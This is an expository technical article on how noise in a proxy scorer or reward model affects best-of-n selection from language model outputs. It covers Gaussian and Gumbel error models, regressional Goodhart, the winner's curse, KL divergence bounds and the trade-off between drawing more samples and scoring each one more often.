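# How the noise of a proxy scorer affects best-of-n selection

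## Best-of-n selection and what noise in a scorer means

Best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling or reranking, is a way to get better output from an AI model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a scorer scores each answer, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The scorer usually approximates something slower or more expensive to measure, such as careful human judgement, so its scores are partly wrong.

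Best-of-n selection is crude but hard to beat. Hilton and Gao reported in a 2022 post for OpenAI that in WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning. They added that the comparison may slightly favor best-of-n, because the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

### One prompt, four answers

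Suppose the prompt asks why the sea is salty and the model writes four answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has an example with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Add some invented errors to those figures:

| Answer | True quality | Error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.67 |
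| D | 0.68 | +0.03 | 0.71 |

Because of its errors, the scorer returns B instead of A, and the user gets 0.70 instead of 0.90. Picking at random would have averaged 0.74, so the scorer did worse than random selection on this unlucky draw.

If the four errors stay the same but B, C and D are much worse answers, with qualities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, the scores become 0.75, 0.60, 0.38 and 0.33. Best-of-n now selects A by a wide margin because the gaps in quality are wider. So the size of the errors means little unless it is compared with the spread of the qualities.

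True quality, f, is the quantity that selection is meant to increase. It has mean μ and standard deviation s across a model's answers to a prompt. The proxy score is f + ε, where ε is the error. The noise level measures the spread of ε. It is the standard deviation σ, or the scale b if ε follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail). Precision is 1/σ² or, for Gumbel errors, 1/b.

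Reliability, ρ², is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. When error and quality are independent, it equals s²/(s² + σ²), and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. In the table, s and σ are both about 0.09, so the reliability is roughly 0.5. With the wider gaps, s rises to 0.23 and the reliability to 0.86.

V(n) is the expected true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns. V(1) is just μ. For a perfect scorer and normally distributed quality, V(n) = μ + s·e_n, where e_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It has no simple general formula, but John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral for any rank, which for the top rank reduces to

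e_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

with φ the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_n | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 | 3.24 |

The entries for 64 and 256 come from a polynomial in log n that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits to the exact values. The last entry comes from the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give for n up to 100 million in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. e_n grows very slowly. Going from 2 to 4 samples raises it from 0.56 to 1.03, a gain of 0.47, while going from 256 to 1,000 adds only 0.41. The upper bound √(2 log n) flattens in the same way. Logarithms here and below are natural.

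### Three things that go by the name of noise

Some scorers redraw their error at each scoring, so the same answer can get a different score each time. A language model acting as judge does this if its verdict is sampled, and so does a test suite that runs a small random batch of tests. Averaging m independent scorings reduces the noise level from σ to σ/√m. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), one run over 48 tasks has a standard deviation of 0.023, and averaging four runs reduces it to about 0.012.

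The same paper bounds how much the winner's measured score overstates its true score. The overstatement is the winner's own error, which cannot exceed the largest of the n errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, that largest error is on average at most σ√(2 log n). For four candidates, the bound is 0.038 with one run each and 0.019 with four runs each.

A learned reward model is a neural network trained to score outputs, usually on pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. It normally gives the same answer the same score each time. If it overrates an answer for being long, it will do so every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce the error. We can still model this error as random across answers, because the answers are drawn at random and each has its own error. Reducing it requires changing the scorer or adding others that make different mistakes.

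A sampled judge will often have both fixed and redrawn errors. If the two are independent and each has variance 1, a single scoring has error variance 2, the average of four scorings has error variance 1.25, and averaging more scorings never brings it below 1.

**Wrong labels in the training data.** Labellers sometimes mark the worse of two answers as better. Training averages out some of these mistakes, and the rest become fixed error in the scorer, so the share of wrong labels does not translate directly into a value of σ. The size of the fixed error depends partly on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests this by training small reward models on clean and on noisy preferences, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and then running best-of-n with each. Scoring an answer again does not reduce this error. Reducing it requires relabelling the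 data or training on more comparisons.

### Why only the ranking matters

Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, so doubling every score or taking its exponential doesn't change which answer wins. More generally, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) states that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves the result unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt also leaves it unchanged, so a scorer that marks all answers to a hard question too low by the same amount still selects the same answer. The σ that matters therefore covers only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt, and an error measured across many prompts at once can badly overstate it.

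The opposite mistake is also possible. A judge may track quality well from prompt to prompt but fail to separate the answers to a single prompt. If it gives all four answers about the sea the same top mark, the choice is random and the expected quality drops from 0.90 to 0.74. Ties caused by rounding matter much less in a large pool. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) used pools of 960 responses whose scores, stored in a coarse 16-bit format, took distinct values for only 6 to 40% of the pool. Without ties, the winner's expected rank, as a fraction of the pool, is n/(n+1), or 0.985 at n = 64. For n of 80 or more, the ties lowered the expected rank by at most about 0.001.

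That rank is a rank by proxy score, though, and a high one guarantees nothing about quality. The link between them is the calibration curve Q(u), the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the score. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

At n = 4, half of that weight lies above the 84th percentile, and at n = 64, half lies above roughly the 99th. If the scores are pure noise, Q is flat at μ and drawing more samples doesn't help. With a good scorer, Q rises towards the highest percentiles, where nearly all the weight lies when n is large.

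Reducing a scorer's noise never makes selection worse if every error shrinks by the same factor. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves this for selectors that keep a fixed share of candidates, showing that smaller errors shift the true values of the selected group upwards, whatever the joint distribution of value and error. The result also holds for best-of-n when scores do not tie, because best-of-n is equivalent to choosing a top share at random, with weights set by n, and then picking a random answer from that share.

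### Measuring how hard the selection pushes

Papers on best-of-n often plot quality against a measure of selection strength, usually KL divergence, instead of against n. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the base model's. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats requires an n of about 60,000, according to the OpenAI post.

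The formula can be derived by arranging all possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, with each answer taking up a width equal to its probability. Drawing n answers and keeping the top scorer is then the same as drawing n uniform points on the line and keeping the rightmost. The rightmost point, u, has density n·u^(n−1). Its divergence from a uniform point is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over that density, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

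This is exact for the point, but the user receives an answer, and many points can give the same answer. Merging outcomes like this can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Hilton and Gao had stated the formula for distributions without point masses, in which no single outcome has a positive probability, but a language model gives a positive probability to every text it can produce. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that for such models the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, and that the many papers that had treated it as the exact value were wrong.

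Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−n). The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is badly wrong for short or multiple-choice answers, but the error hardly matters for long free-form ones. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n−1)δ. At n = 64, with no answer likelier than one in a million, the gap is below 0.01 nats.

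Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the improvement in reward grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, provided the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. But the reward in that bound is the one being maximised, which in practice is the proxy score. If a reward model's scores consisted entirely of error that stayed fixed for each response, selection would move the distribution just as far as it would with a perfect reward model, but average quality would stay at μ. If the errors were instead redrawn at every scoring, picking the top score would be the same as picking at random, and the divergence would be zero.

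### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant. In three of them, the relation between proxy and goal stops holding. This happens in the extremal kind because selection reaches a region where the relation doesn't hold, in the causal kind because an intervention breaks it, and in the adversarial kind because another agent with different goals breaks it.

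In the remaining mechanism, regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model treats the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise, or f + ε with Gaussian ε. An answer with a very high score probably has high quality and probably also a positive error, so its quality will predictably fall short of its score. They call this mechanism the most fundamental of the four and write that "it cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure.

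Answer B's score overstates its quality by 0.10, which matters to someone who wants to know how good the answer is. Someone who only wants the best answer available would care instead that B is 0.20 worse than A. Subtracting a constant from every score could correct the overstatement on average, but it would not change which answer is selected. Selection is still useful under regressional Goodhart, because in the simple model a higher score means higher expected quality. The top-scoring answer therefore has the highest expected quality, even when it is probably not the best answer in the pool.

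That establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. How much quality is lost at a given noise level, and whether drawing more samples can make up the loss, depend on the shape of the errors as well as their spread. Gaussian errors reduce the gain by the same fraction at every n, while Gumbel errors put an upper limit on the gain, however many samples are drawn.

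## Gaussian noise: a constant fraction of the gain is lost

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to one prompt is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and each answer's error is an independent normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then V(n) has an exact formula with a short derivation.

### From score to quality

The score y = f + ε has mean μ and variance s² + σ². To predict an answer's quality from its score, we use the regression line, whose slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Error and quality are independent, so the covariance is just s² and the slope is s²/(s² + σ²). That is the reliability, ρ², and the prediction is

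E[f | y] = μ + ρ²(y − μ).

With a reliability of 0.5, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this linear relationship between score and average quality as its formal version of regressional Goodhart. The relationship is exact when quality and error are both normal, and nearly exact when quality is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. The line slopes upwards, so if this were the only effect, average quality would always rise with the score. In the paper's experiments quality eventually fell, so another effect was also present.

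The line misses each answer's quality by some residual. The residual has mean zero and no correlation with the score, and for jointly normal variables that makes it independent of the score. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so picking the highest one can't favour large or small residuals, and the winner's residual still averages zero. To get the winner's expected quality, we therefore only need to put the expected top score into the line. The top of n scores averages μ + e_n√(s² + σ²), which gives

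V(n) = μ + ρ²·e_n√(s² + σ²) = μ + e_n s²/√(s² + σ²) = μ + ρ e_n s.

A perfect scorer would give μ + e_n s, so noise multiplies the gain by ρ for every n. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), a paper on choosing between the outputs of video models, has the same result under the name "verifier-quality law".

The fraction of the gain kept is ρ, which is larger than the line's slope of ρ², because noise also spreads the scores out and so puts the top score further above the mean. If σ = s, only half of the winner's lead in score is real, but the lead is 1.41 times as large as it would be without noise, so selection keeps 0.5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.71 of the gain.

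Because ρ doesn't depend on n, the gain grows slowly but without limit, like ρs√(2 log n). *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) proves the same formula and also simulates best-of-n. With σ = s, the simulated gain was 1.45s at n = 32, 2.16s at n = 512 and 2.69s at n = 8,192, compared with 1.46s, 2.15s and 2.69s from the formula.

The table shows the gain V(n) − μ in units of s.

| σ/s | Reliability ρ² | Fraction kept ρ | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain, n = 4 | Gain, n = 16 | Gain, n = 64 |
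|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 85% | 0.92 | 1.58 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

The fourth column shows how often the scorer prefers the better of two answers, because developers often report this frequency and rarely report σ. In the Gaussian model, the frequency is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so it can be calculated from ρ and vice versa. A scorer that ranks 65% of pairs correctly keeps less than half of the possible gain. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same relation, but warns that agreement with a noisy verdict isn't the same as agreement with the true value.

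Small amounts of noise reduce the gain only slightly. At σ = s/2, 89% of the gain remains, because the variances add and the error contributes only a fifth of the total. The loss grows quickly as σ increases further. At σ = s and n = 64, halving the noise raises the gain from 1.66s to 2.10s. Achieving the same improvement with more samples would require increasing n to about 400.

### The breeder's equation

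Animal breeders used a version of this formula long before language models existed. A breeder who wants heavier fleeces breeds from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces, but fleece weight depends on feed and weather as well as genes. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes. If it is 0.4 and the selected parents' fleeces average 1 kg more than the flock's, their lambs' fleeces will average about 0.4 kg more.

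In breeding, heritability corresponds to reliability, genes to true quality, and feed and weather to error. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* credits its version of the gain formula to this "breeder's equation", citing a genetics textbook by Falconer and Mackay. In the textbook's terms, the response to selection equals intensity times accuracy times spread, or e_n times ρ times s in the notation used here. The breeder usually keeps a fixed share of the flock, while best-of-n keeps one answer out of n, but this difference affects only the intensity.

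### The winner's curse

The winner's score is, on average, too high. Subtracting V(n) from the expected top score gives the size of the overstatement:

e_n√(s² + σ²) − e_n s²/√(s² + σ²) = e_n σ²/√(s² + σ²).

Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. The overstatement is always σ²/s² times the true gain. At σ = 2s and n = 16, the winner's score is 3.95s above the mean, but its quality is only 0.79s above the mean. Judged by the system's own scores, the gain from best-of-n would look five times as large as it is.

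Drawing more samples increases the overstatement, because e_n rises, even while true quality improves. For four candidates with σ = s, the overstatement is 0.73σ. The general bound of σ√(2 log n) is higher, at 1.67σ, because it must hold for any set of true qualities.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst who estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project tends to be worth less than its estimate. The name seems to have come from this paper, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had co-written a similar analysis at about the same time.

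Their simplest example has three projects that are all worth zero, with errors of standard deviation 1. The average disappointment is 0.85, which is e_3, as the formula above gives for s = 0. With 30 such projects it would be about 2. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because a lucky error is then less likely to decide the winner. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because a mistake in the simulation had made the numbers too small. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* raised the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for projects whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for projects two apart.

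If the scorer's error is independent each time it scores, replacing the winner's score with a fresh one removes the bias, because the winner was not selected using the new score. A learned reward model would give the winner the same inflated score again. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* measured results that had relied on single runs again before reporting them. Each series of experiments tried 10 to about 30 candidate edits over several rounds, and with one run per candidate, the winner's score could be overstated by 0.05 to 0.06, more than the 0.035 that the paper treated as the smallest real difference.

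### Why shrinking the scores changes the estimate and not the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy also works for fixed errors. It uses Bayes' rule to combine each score with a prior belief about how quality varies, then replaces the score with the resulting estimate. In the Gaussian model, this gives the regression line again, which shrinks each score's distance from μ to ρ² times its original value.

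After shrinking, the average winning score is μ + ρ²·e_n√(s² + σ²), which equals V(n), so it no longer overstates quality. The same answer still wins, because shrinking every score by the same factor preserves their order. In the salty sea example, where the reliability was about 0.5, shrinking lowers answer B from 0.80 to 0.77 and answer A from 0.75 to just under 0.75. B still wins, and its score is still above its true quality of 0.70, because the correction holds only on average.

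The shrinkage factor doesn't depend on n, which is a little surprising because the winner's curse does. The raw scores are unbiased among answers of a given quality, meaning that their errors average to zero. But when selecting an answer, we know the scores and not the qualities. The shrunken estimates are unbiased among answers with a given score, no matter how many answers the winner was chosen from.

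*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies shrinkage to invented charities. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors one of 50, so the shrinkage factor is 0.8. Without shrinkage, the top-ranked charity's effect is overestimated by about 50 lives in the median case, or roughly 25%, which agrees with the ratio σ²/s². Shrinkage removes the overestimate in this model. The post also notes that both standard deviations are hard to estimate in practice. If some candidates have noisier scores than others, their shrinkage factors differ, and shrinking can change which candidate ranks first.

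### How many noisy samples equal sixteen clean ones

Drawing more samples can make up for noise. A noisy scorer needs N answers to match a perfect scorer with n answers, where ρe_N = e_n. For n = 16 and σ = s, this means e_N = 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.497. The smallest N for which the expected maximum reaches this value is 98.

A common shortcut replaces e_n with √(2 log n) on both sides. The equation becomes log N = (log n)/ρ², or

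N = n^(1/ρ²),

which gives 16² = 256. This is more than two and a half times too many. The shortcut goes wrong because √(2 log n) is a poor approximation to e_n at these sizes, and it is worse for small n than for large n. At n = 16 it is 33% too high, and at n = 98 it is 21% too high. Between the two, the true e_n rises by the required 41% while √(2 log n) rises by only 29%, so the shortcut has to go on adding samples that aren't needed.

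The shortcut has the right exponent, but it overstates N by a factor that grows slowly with n. A better approximation is e_n² ≈ 2 log n − log log n − 1.38, which for σ = s gives N ≈ 0.71·n²/√(log n), or about 109 at n = 16. To match 64 clean samples, the noisy scorer needs about 1,300, while the shortcut gives 4,096.

The gap between the shortcut's estimate and the number of noisy samples needed grows sharply with the noise level. At σ = s/2, matching 16 clean samples takes 26 noisy ones, and the shortcut gives 32. At σ = 2s, it takes about 15,000, and the shortcut gives more than a million. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives a lower bound that is valid but loose. Since e_N can't exceed √(2 log N), N must be at least exp(e_n²/(2ρ²)), which is 23 for n = 16 and σ = s.

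### More candidates or more scorings

If the scorer redraws its error each time, there is another way to spend the budget. Scoring each answer k times and averaging the results replaces σ² with σ²/k, so the gain becomes

s·e_n/√(1 + σ²/(ks²)).

Take a budget of 64 scorings and suppose that generating answers costs nothing. The gains, in units of s, are as follows.

| Noise | 64 answers, 1 scoring each | 32 answers, 2 each | 16 answers, 4 each | 8 answers, 8 each |
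|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = s/2 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| σ = s | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| σ = 2s | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

With a good scorer, it's best to score as many different answers as possible. At σ = s, scoring each answer once works about as well as scoring it twice. Repeated scoring is clearly better only at σ = 2s, where scoring each answer four times works best.

However, generating an answer usually takes compute too. Suppose it takes as much as nine scorings, and the total compute available is enough for 640 scorings. Scoring an answer a second time then takes much less compute than generating a new one.

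| Noise | 64 answers, 1 scoring each | 40 answers, 7 each | 32 answers, 11 each | 16 answers, 31 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = s/2 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
| σ = s | 1.66 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 1.74 |
| σ = 2s | 1.05 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.66 |

At σ = s, generating 40 answers instead of 64 and using the saved compute to score each one seven times raises the gain by more than a fifth. At σ = 2s, generating 32 answers and scoring each 11 times raises the gain by about 70%.

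The best k for other costs comes from comparing two small changes. Let g be the cost of generating an answer and c the cost of scoring it once. Raising k by 1% increases the gain by σ²/(2(ks² + σ²)) percent through lower noise. It also makes each candidate more expensive, so that n has to fall by kc/(g + kc) percent. If a 1% fall in n lowers e_n by η percent, the best k satisfies

σ²/(2(ks² + σ²)) = η·kc/(g + kc).

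Near n = 40, η is about 0.19, and the solution is k ≈ 6 when σ = s and g and c have the second table's values. When generation takes far more resources than scoring, the best k grows roughly in proportion to σ/s and to the square root of g/c. The exact choice of k matters little, because the gain is nearly flat around its peak. At σ = s, five, six or seven scorings all give 2.02s.

Scoring every answer the same number of times is also somewhat wasteful, since the first scoring clearly rules out many of them. One commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends using the extra measurements on the options that look best, to try to prove them worse than they seem.

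Any part of the error that stays fixed limits how much repeated scoring can help. If σ = s and half of the error variance is fixed, the fraction of the gain kept stays below 0.82, however large k is.

### What the model assumes

**Normal quality.** The formula predicts unlimited gains only because a normal distribution has no maximum, whereas real quality often does. If answers are either right or wrong, selection can at best return a correct answer every time, and it may not get that far. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that as n grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers, and a correlation measured over all answers may be a poor guide to those tails.

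The constant fraction ρ also depends on the error being normal. When quality and error are both normal, the regression of quality on score is a straight line, however high the score. With other error distributions it curves. For example, with Gumbel errors it flattens out at high scores, so the gain has a ceiling.

The formula V(n) = μ + ρe_n s holds even if quality and error are correlated, as long as they are jointly normal. ρ is then still the actual correlation between score and quality, but s²/√(s² + σ²) is no longer the right multiplier of e_n. A scorer that tends to underrate good answers has a lower ρ than its noise level suggests. If it underrates them badly enough, ρ is negative and best-of-n does worse than picking at random.

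The last assumption is **equal noise** for all candidates, which justifies shrinking every score by the same factor. When the noise varies, a very high score is more likely to come from an answer that the scorer scores less accurately, and the answer with the highest score may no longer have the highest expected quality.

The Gaussian model predicts that the fraction of the possible gain a scorer captures equals its correlation with true quality among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared the two for a language model acting as judge. The correlation was 0.27, but the judge captured 21% of the gain instead of the predicted 27%. The paper attributes much of the gap to ties, which the Gaussian model rules out but which occurred 67% of the time. It also lists uneven noise and non-normal tails as possible causes.

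## Gumbel noise: the gain has a ceiling

With Gaussian noise, drawing more samples always helps, though each extra sample helps less. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, the gain approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. The limit depends on the noise level and on how quality varies.

### The shape of the errors

A Gumbel error with scale b is at most x with probability

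exp(−e^(−(x−a)/b)),

where a sets the position of the peak. Changing a shifts every score by the same amount and can't change which answer wins, so we can set it to 0. The standard deviation is πb/√6, or about 1.28b, according to Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*.

The probability of an error above 3b is about 5%, while the probability of one below −3b is about two in a billion. A scorer with Gumbel errors therefore overrates some answers badly but almost never underrates one badly. Far into the right tail, each further b of error is about 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is. In a Gaussian tail, each further step reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last.

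### Which answer wins

Suppose n answers have qualities f_1 to f_n, and each score has an independent Gumbel error of scale b. Answer i then wins with probability

p_i = exp(f_i/b) / Σ exp(f_j/b).

This formula is a softmax, and the result is called the Gumbel-max trick. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) proves it line by line for b = 1, and the proof for any b is short.

Write w_i for exp(f_i/b) and W for the sum of all the w's. Answer i scores at most t if its error is at most t − f_i, which has probability exp(−w_i e^(−t/b)). Differentiating gives the density of its score at t:

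(w_i/b) e^(−t/b) exp(−w_i e^(−t/b)).

For answer i to win with score t, every other answer must score below t. Multiplying the density by the other answers' probabilities adds up the exponents, and the result is

(w_i/W) × (W/b) e^(−t/b) exp(−W e^(−t/b)).

The factor after w_i/W is the density of a Gumbel distribution with scale b and peak at b log W, so it integrates to 1. The probability that answer i wins is therefore w_i/W.

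The four answers about the salty sea have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If b is 0.1, answer A wins 73% of the time, and B, C and D win 10%, 9% and 8%. The expected quality is 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a random choice and 0.90 for a perfect scorer.

The proof also shows that the winning score has the same distribution whichever answer wins, because t appears only in the second factor. *A\* Sampling* (2014) states this as the independence of the maximum and the identity of the winner. In the example, the winning score averages 0.93 after subtracting the average error, so on average it overstates quality by 0.03 when A wins and by 0.25 when D wins. With Gaussian noise, by contrast, an unusually high winning score would be a sign that A had won.

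### What happens as n grows

The softmax selects an answer of quality f with probability proportional to exp(f/b), so better answers are more likely to be selected. Drawing a larger pool adds good and bad answers in the same proportions as before. Once the pool is large, adding more answers hardly changes the probability of selecting an answer of any given quality.

In the limit, the returned answer follows the base model's distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(f/b). Such a reweighting is called an exponential tilt, with strength β = 1/b. The average quality under the tilt is

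E[f·exp(f/b)] / E[exp(f/b)],

where both averages are over the base model's answers. Li proves that the distribution of the winner's quality converges to the tilt whenever E[exp(f/b)] is finite. V(n) also converges to the average above if quality is bounded or normally distributed.

Some such condition is necessary. Li constructs a case in which a few answers are so bad that the best of n has an expected quality of minus infinity for every n, although the tilted distribution has a finite mean. This can't happen if the quality scale is bounded.

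### The ceiling for normally distributed quality

If quality is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, multiplying its density by exp(f/b) gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean of

μ + s²/b.

Halving b doubles this ceiling on the gain. When b = s, the ceiling is one standard deviation above the mean, which a perfect scorer exceeds with four samples.

Li also gives an exact formula for every n:

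V(n) = μ + (s²/b)(1 − E Σp_i²).

It follows from Stein's identity, E[(f_i − μ)g(f_i)] = s²·E[g′(f_i)], which holds for a normal f_i and a smooth, well-behaved function g. Here g is the winning probability p_i, whose derivative with respect to f_i is p_i(1 − p_i)/b. The winner's expected quality above the mean is the sum of E[(f_i − μ)p_i] over all the answers, which equals (s²/b)·E Σp_i(1 − p_i). Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the formula above.

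If the scorer redraws its errors each time, Σp_i² is the probability that two independent scorings of the same pool give the same winner. V(n) therefore comes close to the ceiling when repeated scorings almost never give the same winner, which happens when many answers in the pool have a real chance of winning.

For large n, the expected sum is roughly exp(s²/b²)/n. The gain is therefore close to its ceiling after a few dozen samples when b = s, but a more accurate scorer needs many more. At b = s/3, the exact formula puts the gain within 10% of the ceiling only at about 2,500 samples. With a scorer that accurate, the gain at ordinary values of n is limited mainly by how good the best answer in the pool is.

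Li checked the limit by simulation, with μ = 0 and s = 1. At n = 16,384 samples, the winner's average quality was 1.00 for b = 1 and 1.96 for b = 0.5, compared with ceilings of 1 and 2. For b = 0.5, the exact formula gives about 1.99 at this n, so the 0.03 difference from the simulation is probably sampling error.

Scoring each answer more than once and averaging the scores raises the ceiling, provided the errors are redrawn each time. The average of k Gumbel errors has a right tail that falls off k times as fast, apart from a slowly varying factor. For errors with such tails and bounded quality, a result of Gui and colleagues implies that the limiting tilt has strength k/b instead of 1/b. For normal quality, the corresponding ceiling is μ + ks²/b. Averaging four scores per answer halves the noise's standard deviation and quadruples the largest possible gain.

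The expression s²/b depends on quality being normal far into the upper tail, because the weight exp(f/b) strongly favours the best answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* compared a normal distribution with the scores of a gold reward model, which stands in for true quality in experiments, and found that they differed mainly in the tails. In Li's program-search tests, the normal formula sometimes gave a ceiling above the highest possible score.

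The general formula avoids this. In its expansion for large b, the next term after s²/b is κ₃/(2b²), where κ₃ is the third central moment of quality. If most answers are fairly good and a few are very bad, κ₃ is negative and the ceiling is lower than s²/b.

### Right-or-wrong answers

Let quality be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tilt gives each correct answer exp(1/b) times the weight of a wrong one, so in the limit it multiplies the odds of returning a correct answer by exp(1/b). Gui and colleagues find the same limit for other errors whose right tail falls off like exp(−x/b), including Laplace errors.

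Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and b = 0.5. The odds start at 0.25 and rise to at most 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, which is a success rate of about 65%.

| Success rate | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, b = 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| Perfect scorer | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |

With Gumbel noise, sixteen samples give most of the possible improvement. By then the pool almost always contains a correct answer, but a wrong answer with an inflated score is often selected instead.

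The factor exp(1/b) is the same for easy and hard questions, but its effect on the success rate differs. If only 1% of the answers are correct, the ceiling at b = 0.5 is about 7%. Raising the success rate from 20% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 76, which requires b to be no more than 0.23.

### Compared with Gaussian noise of the same variance

The table shows the gain V(n) − μ when s = b = 1 and the Gaussian errors have the same standard deviation as the Gumbel errors, 1.28. The gain is calculated from the exact formula for Gumbel noise and from ρe_n s for Gaussian noise.

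| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Gaussian | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.74 | None |

The gains under Gumbel and Gaussian noise agree to within about 5% for up to four samples, and the Gumbel gain is slightly larger at n = 2. The Gaussian gain passes the Gumbel ceiling at about n = 12, where the Gumbel gain is 0.83. By n = 64, the Gaussian gain is about 1.5 times the Gumbel gain.

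Gumbel and Gaussian noise give similar results at first because they affect comparisons between two answers in nearly the same way. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one. If two answers differ in quality by one standard deviation of the error, the scorer rates the better one higher 78% of the time with Gumbel noise and 76% with Gaussian noise. For a difference of two standard deviations, the figures are 93% and 92%.

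Li gives two ways to match a logistic curve to Gaussian errors. For the curves to agree on answers of nearly equal quality, 1/b should be 1.128/σ. The best fit over all quality differences has 1/b of about 1.20/σ. Matching the variances gives a slightly higher value, 1.28/σ, which explains the small Gumbel advantage at n = 2.

These are calculations, not measurements on real scorers. They imply that the two shapes are hard to tell apart when fitting a noise model to pairwise preferences, or to best-of-n results with n up to 4, even though they give very different predictions for n = 256.

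### How far the outputs move

Fixed and redrawn errors of the same size give the same V(n), but different KL divergences between the returned answers and the base model's.

With redrawn Gumbel noise, an answer's chance of winning depends only on its quality and the quality of its competitors. The returned distribution therefore converges to the tilt, and its divergence from the base model levels off. For normally distributed quality, the limit is the divergence between two normal distributions of standard deviation s whose means are s²/b apart:

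(s²/b)² / (2s²) = s²/(2b²).

At b = s this is 0.5 nats, and at b = s/2 it is 2 nats.

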